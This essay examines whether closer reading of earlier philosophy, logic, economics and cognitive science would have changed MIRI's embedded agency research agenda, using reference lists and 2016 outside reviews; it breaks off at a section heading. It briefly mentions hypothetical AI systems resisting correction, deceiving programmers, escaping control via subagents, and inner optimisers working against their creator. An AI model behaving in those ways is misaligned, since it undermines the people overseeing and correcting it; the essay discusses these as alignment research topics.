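# Would reading earlier traditions have changed the embedded agency research agenda?

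## The embedded agency agenda and the earlier traditions

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of their environment, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. An agent here is anything that takes in information and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out the subject under that name in 2018 as a list of unsolved theoretical problems. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI had published an earlier version of the list in 2014 as "Agent Foundations".

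Philosophers, logicians, economists, engineers and psychologists had by then worked on related questions for decades. Reading them more closely might have saved MIRI's researchers some effort or sent them in another direction. Or MIRI's researchers may have been asking formal questions that the earlier thinkers had never posed. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing what the problems are and who had worked on related ones.

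### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant start from the opposite case, an agent that stands outside its environment. Their model for it is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first published in 2000. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter 2012) describes a series of cycles in which the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The reward can be zero in nearly every cycle. A chess player, for example, might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for the moves in between. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of fixed length.

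AIXI starts out not knowing what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into observations and rewards. A program of ℓ bits gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program. Simple worlds therefore start with a large advantage over complicated ones. AIXI learns by dropping every program that would have produced something other than what it actually saw, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. To choose an action, it averages the total reward it would receive over the rest of its life across the remaining programs, using their weights and assuming that it will also pick the best action at each later step. It then takes the action with the highest average.

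No computer can carry this out exactly, and Hutter calls AIXI a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. Scaled-down approximations can run, and one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The ideal version remains a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) takes "Universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, as the end point of the scale of machine intelligence.

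In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that AIXI cannot appear, exactly as it is, in any world it considers, because all of those worlds are computable and AIXI is not. They do not object that AIXI is impossible to run. They compare themselves to a computer science theorist who, when a programmer dismisses an abstract model as too slow, replies that the model is there to explain something and was never meant to be run.

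They call agents of this kind "dualistic". The agent exists outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept this criticism and describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Nothing in the environment can change AIXI's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. A robot built on that assumption could learn that hammers dent metal, but it could not represent the possibility that a hammer blow to its own processor would change how it chooses.

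### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant make the contrast with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead, and is uncertain only about which game it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game, and for his purposes he might as well be an indivisible atom that never changes. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent in Alexei's position.

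Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed actions into, and the action she takes is itself a fact about that world. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be "better" than the ones she does not take. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it, let alone the enormous collection that AIXI begins with. She can alter herself, so she has to worry about whether her altered self will still want the same things. Some of her parts may also start working against her.

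An embedded agent, on this account, has four features:

- It lacks well-defined input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its environment.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- Its parts are similar to the parts of the environment.

These overlap a good deal. An agent can improve itself only because it has parts to rearrange. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then there is no longer one clean place where the agent's output enters the world. Demski and Garrabrant warn against reading the list as a partition, but they use it to divide the subject into four groups of problems:

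- Decision theory is the problem of saying what the best action is when the agent's choice is itself part of the world, which turns out to be hard even for an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill.
- Embedded world-models is the problem of forming good beliefs about a world that does not fit inside the agent's head, with too little computing power to work out everything that those beliefs imply.
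- Robust delegation is the problem of building a more capable successor or helper, or growing into one, that reliably serves the original agent's goals.
- Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from pursuing other ends, including parts that the agent creates by accident while searching for a solution to something else.

### From the 2014 agenda to the 2018 text

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had arrived at much the same problems from a practical worry. They expected AI systems to become smarter than people eventually, and they argued that almost any goal would give such a system reason to acquire resources and resist correction. So they asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers fix their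 mistakes. These questions led to six research topics, which they chose partly because few other people were working on them.

Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to explain the kind of answer they wanted. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the full tree, but the idea makes clear what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess, before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

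The 2018 text regroups these topics. The table lists that text's main open problems beside the corresponding headings in the 2014 agenda.

| Problem group in 2018 | Main open problems | Headings in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Logical counterfactuals (what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not give); worlds with copies or reliable predictors of the agent; logical updatelessness (acting as one's earlier self would have committed to act, for a reasoner who cannot foresee every possibility) | Decision theory |
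| Embedded world-models | Logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes); models of one world at several levels of detail; ontological crises (finding that one's goals refer to things that a better theory leaves out) | Realistic world-models; logical uncertainty |
| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection (trusting an agent smarter than oneself without being able to predict its particular actions); learning what the original agent values; corrigibility (a successor's willingness to let others modify it) | Vingean reflection; error-tolerant agent designs; value specification |
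| Subsystem alignment | Searching for solutions without producing optimisers that work against the searcher | None |

The topics of the embedded agency agenda only roughly match those of Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda. For instance, models at several levels of detail were part of value specification in 2014. Subsystem alignment is the real addition, though Soares and Fallenstein mentioned in passing that a system might escape its programmers' control by creating subagents.

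Demski and Garrabrant call the result largely a "refactoring", a programming term for reorganising code without changing what it does. The stated reason for the research changed more. The 2014 agenda listed things that would be useful to understand in order to align AI systems. In 2018 the same items became parts of one mystery about how agency works. The afterword to the series, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), presents them as an "intellectual puzzle" and not as an "instrumental strategy", and denies that each puzzle matches a particular way a future AI system will fail. It still gives safety as the ultimate motive, arguing that people who build powerful systems with confused basic concepts will be in a bad position, and that ordinary AI research is unlikely to clear up the confusion along the way.

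Demski and Garrabrant compare their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Engineers work backwards from what the finished system has to do, while Demski and Garrabrant work forwards from whatever seems confusing, hoping to understand enough that the alignment problem becomes manageable. In the discussion below *Embedded Agents*, the post that opened their series, the lead of MIRI's agent foundations team illustrates this with an anecdote from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Garrabrant had given Hubinger a puzzle about steering simple robots through an arbitrary maze. Hubinger proposed solutions, looked for counterexamples and fixed the flaws he found. Garrabrant usually proved everything he could about the robots until one of the results gave him a solution. The team lead thought the story did not quite capture the approach but had no better one, and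 added that such work is more likely to pay off if there is plenty of time left.

According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, the text first came out in 2018, a lightly rewritten paper followed in early 2019, and the two authors substantially updated every version in August 2020.

### The earlier traditions

Seven bodies of work begun before 2014 deal with reasoners that are limited or are part of the world they reason about.

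Philosophical decision theory began with the question of how to act well when the outcome is uncertain. Soares and Fallenstein trace it from Pascal in the seventeenth century, through the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939, to philosophers such as Richard Jeffrey, David Lewis and James Joyce. Its best-known modern dispute dates from 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has set the rewards according to a forecast of the player's choice. Evidential decision theorists recommend the action the player would be most glad to learn they had taken, while causal decision theorists consider only what the action causes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two identical copies of an AI agent that can each cooperate with or betray the other. Causal reasoning leads each copy to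 betray, since its choice cannot affect the other's, while evidential reasoning leads it to cooperate, since the other will make the same choice.

Other philosophers and logicians studied conditionals whose "if" part could not possibly be true, such as "if seven were not a prime number". On the standard accounts, which Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and Lewis in 1973, a conditional is true when its "then" part holds in the nearest possible worlds where its "if" part holds. If there are no such worlds, the conditional is true whatever its "then" part is. Impossible-worlds semantics adds worlds where contradictions or false mathematics hold. Jaakko Hintikka used these worlds in 1975 to describe people who do not see all the consequences of what they know, and from the 1990s Daniel Nolan and others used them to analyze conditionals with impossible "if" parts.

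Ordinary probability theory also assumes logical omniscience: a reasoner who knows the rules of arithmetic must already be certain of every theorem. In 1967, Ian Hacking asked what odds someone should give on a mathematical statement they can neither prove nor refute. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the technical work of assigning probabilities to sentences of logic goes back at least to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 with a paper on reasoners with limited resources.

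The economics of delegation deals with the principal-agent problem, which is how to get someone with other interests or more information to act on one's behalf. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described a large case of it, the company owned by shareholders but run by managers. Stephen Ross, Bengt Holmström and others developed formal models in the 1970s, most of which concern contracts that tie an agent's pay to what the principal can observe. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it, comes from Charles Goodhart's writing on British monetary policy in the same decade.

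W. V. Quine named naturalized epistemology in a 1969 essay. Older theories of knowledge had tried to justify science from some secure place outside it. Quine thought there was no such place, and asked how a physical creature gets from the stimulation of its senses to a theory of the world that includes the creature itself. The tradition's favourite image is Otto Neurath's earlier one of sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea without ever docking.

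Cybernetics developed in the 1940s around the question of how a machine or an animal keeps to a goal despite disturbances from its environment. Norbert Wiener's 1948 book gave the field its name, and its central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat compares a room's temperature with a target and turns the heating on or off. W. Ross Ashby developed the theory of regulation in the 1950s. By the 1970s, Heinz von Foerster and others were studying systems that include their own observer.

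Embodied and situated cognition is the loosest of the seven traditions. Its adherents ask how much thinking depends on the body and its surroundings rather than on computation inside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* lists among its sources the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who published his main books on perception in 1966 and 1979. The landmarks in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Grounded Cognition* include George Lakoff and Mark Johnson on metaphor in 1980, Rodney Brooks on robots in 1991 and Edwin Hutchins in 1995. Hutchins studied how the crew of a large Navy ship divides up the work of navigation, which is too much for any one person. One branch of the field is called "embedded cognition", but "embedded" has a narrower meaning there than at MIRI. It refers to the idea that people can make a mental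 task easier by arranging their surroundings well. For example, children find a quarter of eight more easily by handling pieces of a pie than by looking at them.

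## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

### The two positions

A commenter who had entered a philosophy PhD program criticized MIRI's researchers in an online discussion of another researcher's alignment plan, which began with clearing up confusion about what agency is. The commenter was surprised by the "lack of attention to the philosophical literature on theories of mind and agency" from the past fifty years, and found it odd that people from computer science, cognitive science and statistics took up plainly philosophical questions as though nobody had studied them before. The commenter had attended MIRI's conferences and shared its worries when starting the PhD, but changed sides after reading Wittgenstein.

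The recommended reading was encyclopedia entries on action and mind, then the works in their bibliographies. The commenter added the philosophy of biology, where people have long tried to explain what makes it true that an organ has a function or an organism has a goal. In a separate discussion, a researcher who studies agency empirically complained that the AI safety community is bad at absorbing knowledge from elsewhere. The researcher blamed this partly on the community's founders and partly on what its forums reward.

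One respondent told the philosopher that philosophers had no real grasp of complex but finite computations until computers became common. This respondent thought neuroscientists and computer scientists now do the useful work on minds, and found it unclear what concrete problem more philosophy would solve. Another suspected the philosopher of trying to rule out hard problems by insisting that words cannot be used in certain ways. The philosopher rejected that charge but agreed that engineers may well build intelligent machines without any general theory of agency.

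Neither side discussed specific cases. The commenter named authors to read but no result that would settle an item on MIRI's list, and the replies were about what philosophy as a whole can do.

MIRI's position comes from the discussion below *Embedded Agents*, where a reader asked whether embedded agency had a recognised link with embodied cognition. Someone from MIRI answered that running on physical hardware can be enough to raise all the problems on the list, even for an AI system with no robot body. They considered embedded agency closer to bounded optimality, which is the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, and to the philosophers' project of "naturalizing" concepts, as in Quine's naturalized epistemology. MIRI had first called its subject "naturalized agency", but changed the name because computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized"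 meant and the answer was always "embedded". According to a second reply, the way an agent is embodied matters to its thinking in embodied cognition, while in embedded agency the fact that it is embodied matters.

That distinction is useful but a little too neat. In the 1990s, at least one researcher in embodied AI already counted software without a physical body as embodied, provided it was an autonomous agent situated in an environment. The distinction also applies to only one of the seven traditions. In its reply, MIRI acknowledged a family resemblance to naturalized epistemology, but that doesn't show how much, if anything, it had learned from Quine's successors.

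### Three versions of the claim

"Closer reading would have helped" can mean that the same answers would have come sooner. The philosophy-trained commenter meant this when suggesting that people who knew the earlier work could speed up their own. Suppose a logician proved a theorem in 1980 and a MIRI researcher spent the spring of 2015 proving it again. Reading the earlier proof would have saved the researcher those months, but MIRI's eventual results would have been much the same.

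The claim can also mean that the researchers would have chosen other problems. The alignment plan gives an example of how this might happen. MIRI's researchers had studied "tiling", in which an agent builds a successor like itself, which builds another, and so on. They framed this as a question about what one formal proof system can prove about the next. The plan's author, who wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria and markets, saw tiling as a baseline model of evolution. On that reading, the natural next step is to add small copying errors and compare the model with what real organisms do. Claims of this sort are hard to check because researchers wrote no papers on the problems they didn't choose.

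Or it can mean that the researchers would have dropped some problems as confused. This was the commenter's own considered view, since they thought the demand for a general theory of agency should be dissolved rather than met. The word "confused" needs care because alignment researchers often apply it to themselves. *We are confused about agency* takes it to suggest that people lack even the right concepts for discussing agency, which is roughly what the researcher John Wentworth argues, and puts about 65% on this description being incorrect. But even if Wentworth is right, a lack of concepts is a reason to look for them, and dropping a question is justified only if someone shows that it rests on a mistake.

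Some version of the claim may be true for one problem while no version is true for another. Two of the versions can't both be true of the same problem, because reading earlier traditions can't have led researchers both to answer a question faster and to abandon it.

### Four questions for each problem

The claim becomes checkable when it concerns one problem and one body of earlier work:

1. Was a matching result available in time?
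2. Did the researchers know it?
3. Did it answer the same question?
4. Did anything change when someone later brought it in?

"In time" means before the researchers did most of their work on the problem, which may be well before 2018. Two of the decision theory references in Demski and Garrabrant's bibliography are forum posts from 2009. A philosophy paper from 2012 could therefore have helped with the 2014 agenda, but not with those posts.

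A citation is good evidence that a researcher knew of a work, but a missing citation is weak evidence that they did not. The bibliography for the embedded agency series has 51 entries, of which only three date from before 2009: a book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Goodhart on monetary policy, and a management science paper on why the option that looks best tends to disappoint. It omits Wald, Lewis, Łoś and Gaifman, all of whom Soares and Fallenstein had credited in 2014, so judging by the bibliography alone would understate how much older work MIRI had read. Authors also stop citing ideas that everyone in their field takes for granted. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", which Muller, in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, describes as an idea succeeding so completely that people forget its source.

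Demski and Garrabrant describe their subject as the obstacles to formalising good reasoning for agents inside their environments. An earlier result would therefore have answered their question only if it was a definition, a theorem or a proof of impossibility that applies to such agents. An informal argument could still matter by giving the researchers a reason to ask a different question.

The last question comes closest to an experiment. If researchers needed an old result to make progress, learning of it should have had some effect, such as a new theorem or a change of topic. The test is imperfect because the person who introduces the old work usually brings new ideas too, and because everyone may have moved on to other problems by then.

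Medicine has a case in which all four answers are fairly clear. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical papers whose authors hardly ever cited one another. In one set, researchers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold, had unusually viscous blood and platelets that clumped too readily. In the other, researchers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and platelets less prone to clump. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Three years later, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease.

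Both groups had measured the same properties of blood and their findings were available, but the specialists had apparently not connected them. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge", and the trial bore out part of his prediction. The case is the best kind of evidence that a field can miss useful published work, partly because Swanson made the prediction before anyone knew the answer. But these findings were easy to connect, because blood viscosity means the same thing in a paper on fish oil as in a paper on Raynaud's, whereas "belief" or "agent" may not mean the same thing to a philosopher and a computer scientist.

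For the agenda, each version of the claim needs different evidence:

| Version of the claim | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|
| The same answers would have come sooner | A matching result existed, the researchers did not know it, and they later worked out the same thing for themselves |
| Other problems would have been chosen | Earlier work gave a good reason to prefer another problem, and researchers who later learned of it changed direction |
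| Some problems would have been dropped as confused | Earlier work showed that the question rested on a mistake, and researchers who later learned of it gave the question up |

### How such judgements go wrong

Hindsight is the main danger. Anyone who knows how a problem was resolved can search the older literature for the answer and will often find something that looks like it, but the researchers had to search without knowing what they were looking for.

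Studies of science give some idea of how often different people make the same discovery. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases in 1922. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* mentions Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) put the number of recorded cases in the thousands. Some were nearly simultaneous, while in others one scientist repeated a discovery that another had made years before. *Classics in Historiography of Science* repeats Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown until others made them again after his death.

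Merton concluded that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. In Brooke's summary, these are cases in which one scientist forestalled the rest, and someone else would have made Darwin's discovery if he had not. The idea was itself reached more than once. According to Merton, Francis Bacon had set down its main ingredients some 350 years earlier, and people as different as Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein had since arrived at it.

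If independent rediscovery is normal in science, as Merton argued, a MIRI researcher's reinvention of an old result is poor evidence of unusual neglect. Merton's view also favours the most modest version of the claim, because when several people are likely to reach a discovery anyway, missing an earlier paper delays them but seldom prevents them from finding the answer.

Merton warned, however, that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many attempts it takes to make success likely. Judgements about reading older work have a similar gap, because people can easily point to an old paper that turned out to matter, but nobody counts the ones that looked just as promising and would have led nowhere.

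Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiple discoveries among more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as versions of one discovery if each had independently displaced the same older reference, meaning roughly that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. Breakthroughs tended to come in multiples, as Merton had held. But the number of versions per discovery had a long tail, with a few discoveries made far more often than the rest, whereas Merton had expected a Poisson distribution, in which the counts would stay fairly close to an average. A general rate of rediscovery is therefore a poor guide to any particular problem on MIRI's list.

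Someone using the method of Li and colleagues could also mistake a resemblance for a match. Two papers can replace the same predecessor without answering the same question. Shared words cause even more confusion. In the economics of delegation, an "agent" acts on someone else's behalf, while an agent in MIRI's sense may act only for itself. "Embedded" also means different things in cognitive science and at MIRI. Conversely, a reader can miss a real match because two fields use different words. Specialists on fish oil and specialists on Raynaud's shared little vocabulary beyond the blood measurements that connected their subjects.

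People who make these judgements also tend to forget that reading takes time. Suppose a researcher needs three months to learn a literature that has a one in ten chance of containing something that saves a year. The expected saving is a little over a month, so on average the researcher loses nearly two months. The odds improve a great deal if someone who knows the literature can point to the right paper, so a specific recommendation is much more useful than a vague one to read more philosophy.

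Not reading earlier work can also do less harm than it seems to. Complaints about repeated work go back at least to 1828, when followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon lamented that isolated scientists risked redoing experiments others had already done. Merton thought the complaint was fair for routine problems but mistaken for basic ones, where several independent attempts make it more likely that someone succeeds. Repetition also helps to confirm a result, although people have sometimes arrived independently at the same mistake. A published discovery may also go unnoticed, and Merton compared such a finding to a signal lost in noise, which someone has to send again. A MIRI researcher who rederived an old theorem may have wasted months and still been the first person to bring it to the attention of anyone working on AI.

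## What the researchers had already read

By the end of 2014 MIRI's researchers had read widely in philosophical decision theory and knew some of the main work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Their main texts cite nothing from cybernetics, embodied cognition or the economics of contracts. Anyone who says they should have engaged with earlier traditions has to mean more than the reading they had already done.

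### Three reference lists

Most of the evidence comes from the reference lists of the 2014 agenda, the paper version of *Embedded Agency*, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a companion paper that sets out the agenda's decision theory problem in detail.

| Field | 2014 agenda | *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* | *Embedded Agency* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment, including MIRI's own reports and forum posts | 26 | 12 | 50 |
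| Other AI and computing | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| Philosophy | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Logic and computability | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics, game theory, management and statistics | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Other | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 56 | 54 | 63 |

Some items could go under two headings. The table counts Gaifman's 2004 paper as logic, for instance, but it appeared in a philosophy journal. The lists also understate the work behind the agenda. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the agenda had six supporting papers, of which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* is only one.

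Philosophy makes up more than half of the references in the decision theory paper but about one in twenty in *Embedded Agency*. Demski and Garrabrant may still have had the older work in mind, because by 2018 MIRI had its own summaries to cite in place of most of the philosophers. *Embedded Agency* refers readers to a 2017 paper by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, for an introduction to problems like Newcomb's, and it cites a 2015 MIRI report for logical uncertainty.

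Only eight of the 63 items come from outside AI and alignment. Three are by philosophers: Nozick on Newcomb's problem, Allan Gibbard and William Harper on causal decision theory, and Nagel. Two are by logicians. The others are Goodhart's paper, the management science paper on disappointing choices, and a 1993 paper by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on players who learn to predict one another. MIRI's online bibliography for nearly the same text lists just three of the eight.

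Across all three lists, the coverage of the seven earlier traditions is very uneven:

| Tradition | Cited in at least one list | Cited in none |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical decision theory | Nozick, Jeffrey, Lewis, Gibbard and Harper, Joyce and many others | Pascal, though the text names him |
| Conditionals with impossible "if" parts | Nobody | Stalnaker, Lewis's 1973 book, Hintikka, Nolan |
| Probability without logical omniscience | Łoś, Gaifman | Hacking |
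| Economics of delegation | Goodhart | Berle and Means, Ross, Holmström |
| Naturalized epistemology | Nobody, unless Nagel counts | Quine, Neurath |
| Cybernetics | Nobody | Wiener, Ashby, von Foerster |
| Embodied and situated cognition | Nobody | Merleau-Ponty, Gibson, Brooks, Hutchins |

Several of the gaps are in places where the researchers used a tradition's own vocabulary. The agenda cites a 2013 forum post for "naturalized induction", the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant introduce robust delegation as a special type of principal-agent problem but cite no economist on contracts. They also point out that their examples require reasoning about logical impossibilities, which they say "rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning", but they don't say which accounts are left.

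### The verdict on philosophers' decision theory

In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein explicitly assess one earlier tradition, philosophical decision theory. They grant that philosophers have studied the subject extensively, but conclude that "no satisfactory method of counterfactual reasoning yet answers this particular question". They wanted a procedure that takes a description of a world, an agent inside it and a set of preferences, and returns the best action available to that agent. A deterministic program will only ever take one of its available actions, so identifying the best one requires logical counterfactuals.

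Their companion paper shows that they had good grounds for this opinion, at least about the two standard theories. The philosopher Ellery Eells had defended evidential decision theory by arguing that an agent who knows itself well enough will usually avoid the theory's best-known mistake, choosing an action because it would be good news. Soares and Fallenstein designed a case to get around this defence. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the program's reply perfectly. The researcher sends a demand for $100 million in only two situations: there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. When the demand arrives, an evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal, and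 a program known to reason this way will receive the demand whenever there isn't one.

MIRI's researchers also credited philosophers with versions of two ideas they favoured. The first was to choose a whole policy in advance and stick to it, which they traced to David Gauthier in 1994 and also found in a 2010 paper by Christopher Meacham. The second was to treat a decision as the output of an algorithm, so that every copy of the algorithm decides alike. They reported that Yudkowsky in 2010 and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in 2012 had discovered this independently. These citations show what MIRI knew by 2014, but not what Wei Dai had read when he combined the two ideas in a forum post in 2009.

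A citation also doesn't show what a reader took from a work. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 paper by Joyce whose title mentions "the possibility of predicting one's own actions", which is close to one of the agenda's central difficulties, but they cite it only as an example of the view that it is rational to betray an exact copy of oneself.

The verdict is less secure for philosophy as a whole. Near the end of the companion paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask what follows when a program breaks the laws of logic by giving an output it cannot give, which laws it breaks, and how this affects other statements. Nolan and others had been writing about conditionals of that kind since the 1990s, and the paper cites none of them. But Soares and Fallenstein did write that it was unclear whether such questions were meaningful or had a satisfactory answer, so a philosopher who raised that doubt would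 not have told them anything new.

### The four selection rules

The agenda's authors chose problems by four rules, and one of them bears directly on whether more reading would have mattered.

- **Tractable.** The problem had to be concrete enough for someone to make progress immediately, without waiting for smarter-than-human AI.
- **Uncrowded.** Few people could be working on it already, and ordinary AI research had to be unlikely to solve it.
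- **Focused.** A solution had to help with building aligned systems in particular, since many researchers were already trying to make AI more capable.
- **Unsafe to hand over to machines.** An AI system with poor eyesight but good engineering skills could safely improve its own vision. A system with reasons to deceive its programmers could not safely work out how to stop AI systems deceiving people.

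Program verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should, failed the second rule. Soares and Fallenstein called it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but left it out mainly because an active community was already studying it.

Reading could therefore have led MIRI to drop a problem from the list without finding anything wrong with it. Suppose someone there had spent 2013 on the economics of delegation and found hundreds of papers on how to control a better-informed agent. Under the second rule, this would have been a reason to leave the subject to economists, even though a question that many people already study can still be a good one. Such a case would support the claim that MIRI would have chosen other problems.

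The rule was weaker than this suggests because the researchers applied it to narrow questions. They described decision theory as a busy field but kept it on the list because they thought nobody had answered their version of the question. Almost any topic can pass if its question is narrow enough. The agenda also offers little evidence that its topics were uncrowded. In the closing discussion, the researchers call them "certainly not very crowded" and then turn to whether progress is possible. The citations give that remark some support for decision theory and logical uncertainty, but the works cited on the problem of trusting a smarter successor are mostly MIRI's own.

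The researchers even returned to program verification, in a narrower form. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, the agenda's second author, and Ramana Kumar published work on how a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, could reason about its own proofs. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016), MIRI's director explained that the field was vibrant but would not necessarily develop tools for AI systems that change themselves, and that MIRI wanted to nudge it in that direction. So when the researchers knew a crowded field well, they looked for the part that nobody was working on, and they might have done the same with economics.

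In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant gave a different account of how the problems were chosen. They say that both their problems and those of 2014 came from asking which aspects of real-world optimization seemed most conceptually confusing. The two accounts are compatible if confusion suggested the problems and the four rules then filtered them. But someone who wants to understand a confusing thing has no reason to drop it because many others are studying it, unless their work has cleared up the confusion.

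### The outside reviews of 2016

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to judge MIRI's research before deciding how much to give. MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered particularly noteworthy, four on logical uncertainty and one on proof assistants. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, so their reports are much better evidence about MIRI's use of computer science than about its use of philosophy or economics.

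The review form included a question about whether each paper had built on the most important prior work. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the answers for the three papers that were public at the time.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best. Its reviewer thought it built suitably on earlier work, especially since one of its authors had done some of that work. The reviewer also estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Kumar was a major contributor to the proof assistant they used. This is only one paper, but it is the clearest case of MIRI working with someone from an established field.

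The paper on learning with delays drew more criticism. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor had studied a forecaster who makes a prediction at every step but may wait longer and longer to learn the right answers, as happens when the predictions are about slow computations. One reviewer listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback, some of which the paper had missed. The reviewer considered the researchers knowledgeable but said they had misdescribed a 2013 paper, whose main result did not need a fixed limit on the delays. The reviewer also said that an existing framework would have worked perfectly well for them, that they had not discussed the simplest standard algorithm, and that an important proof had errors. Even so, the reviewer had not seen either of their main results before.

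The second reviewer of the same paper said its setup was "pretty novel" and so did not draw on prior work. Both reviewers were experts in the right field and had read the same few pages, but they disagreed about whether a relevant literature existed. If the first reviewer was right, reading that literature would have saved the authors from rebuilding a framework and perhaps from some mistakes. That fits the most modest version of the claim, that MIRI would have reached the same answers sooner.

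The reviewers of the third paper, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, suggested less closely related work. One would have asked for a comparison with E. Mark Gold's work on language identification, a line of research from the 1960s on whether a learner can eventually settle on the right grammar from examples. The other named proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be. Neither said that this work already contained the paper's result, and the first knew of nobody doing anything quite like it. The first reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

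Soares replied that the difference was deliberate. MIRI expected to have more effect by picking questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science, hoping that some deep problems were merely awkward and not especially hard. He called this picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches, and said that such questions were often a poor fit for universities, which was partly why a nonprofit should work on them. He called MIRI's use of causal diagrams for non-causal connections a strange approach to philosophical decision theory, but said it had answered a question. He largely agreed with the critics about the two papers on logical uncertainty, writing that neither was compelling alone and that their value lay in a later result that combined their advantages.

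This is a reasonable defence of asking unusual questions, but a less convincing one of overlooking papers on delayed feedback. The researchers had chosen to work in that framework, so at least one of them needed to know what had already been published in it.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000. One of its reservations was MIRI's limited engagement with mainstream academia, but the example it gave was a lack of hands-on experience with machine learning. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the work was good. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) later recommended a further $3.75 million over three years.

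The 2016 assessment compared the reviewed work with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought that a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time. Supervisors tell students which papers to read, so part of the difference may come from working outside a field. But supervisors also catch errors and steer students away from unpromising problems, and the advisers did not estimate how much each kind of help contributed.

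## Testing the claim on logical counterfactuals

### The five-and-ten problem

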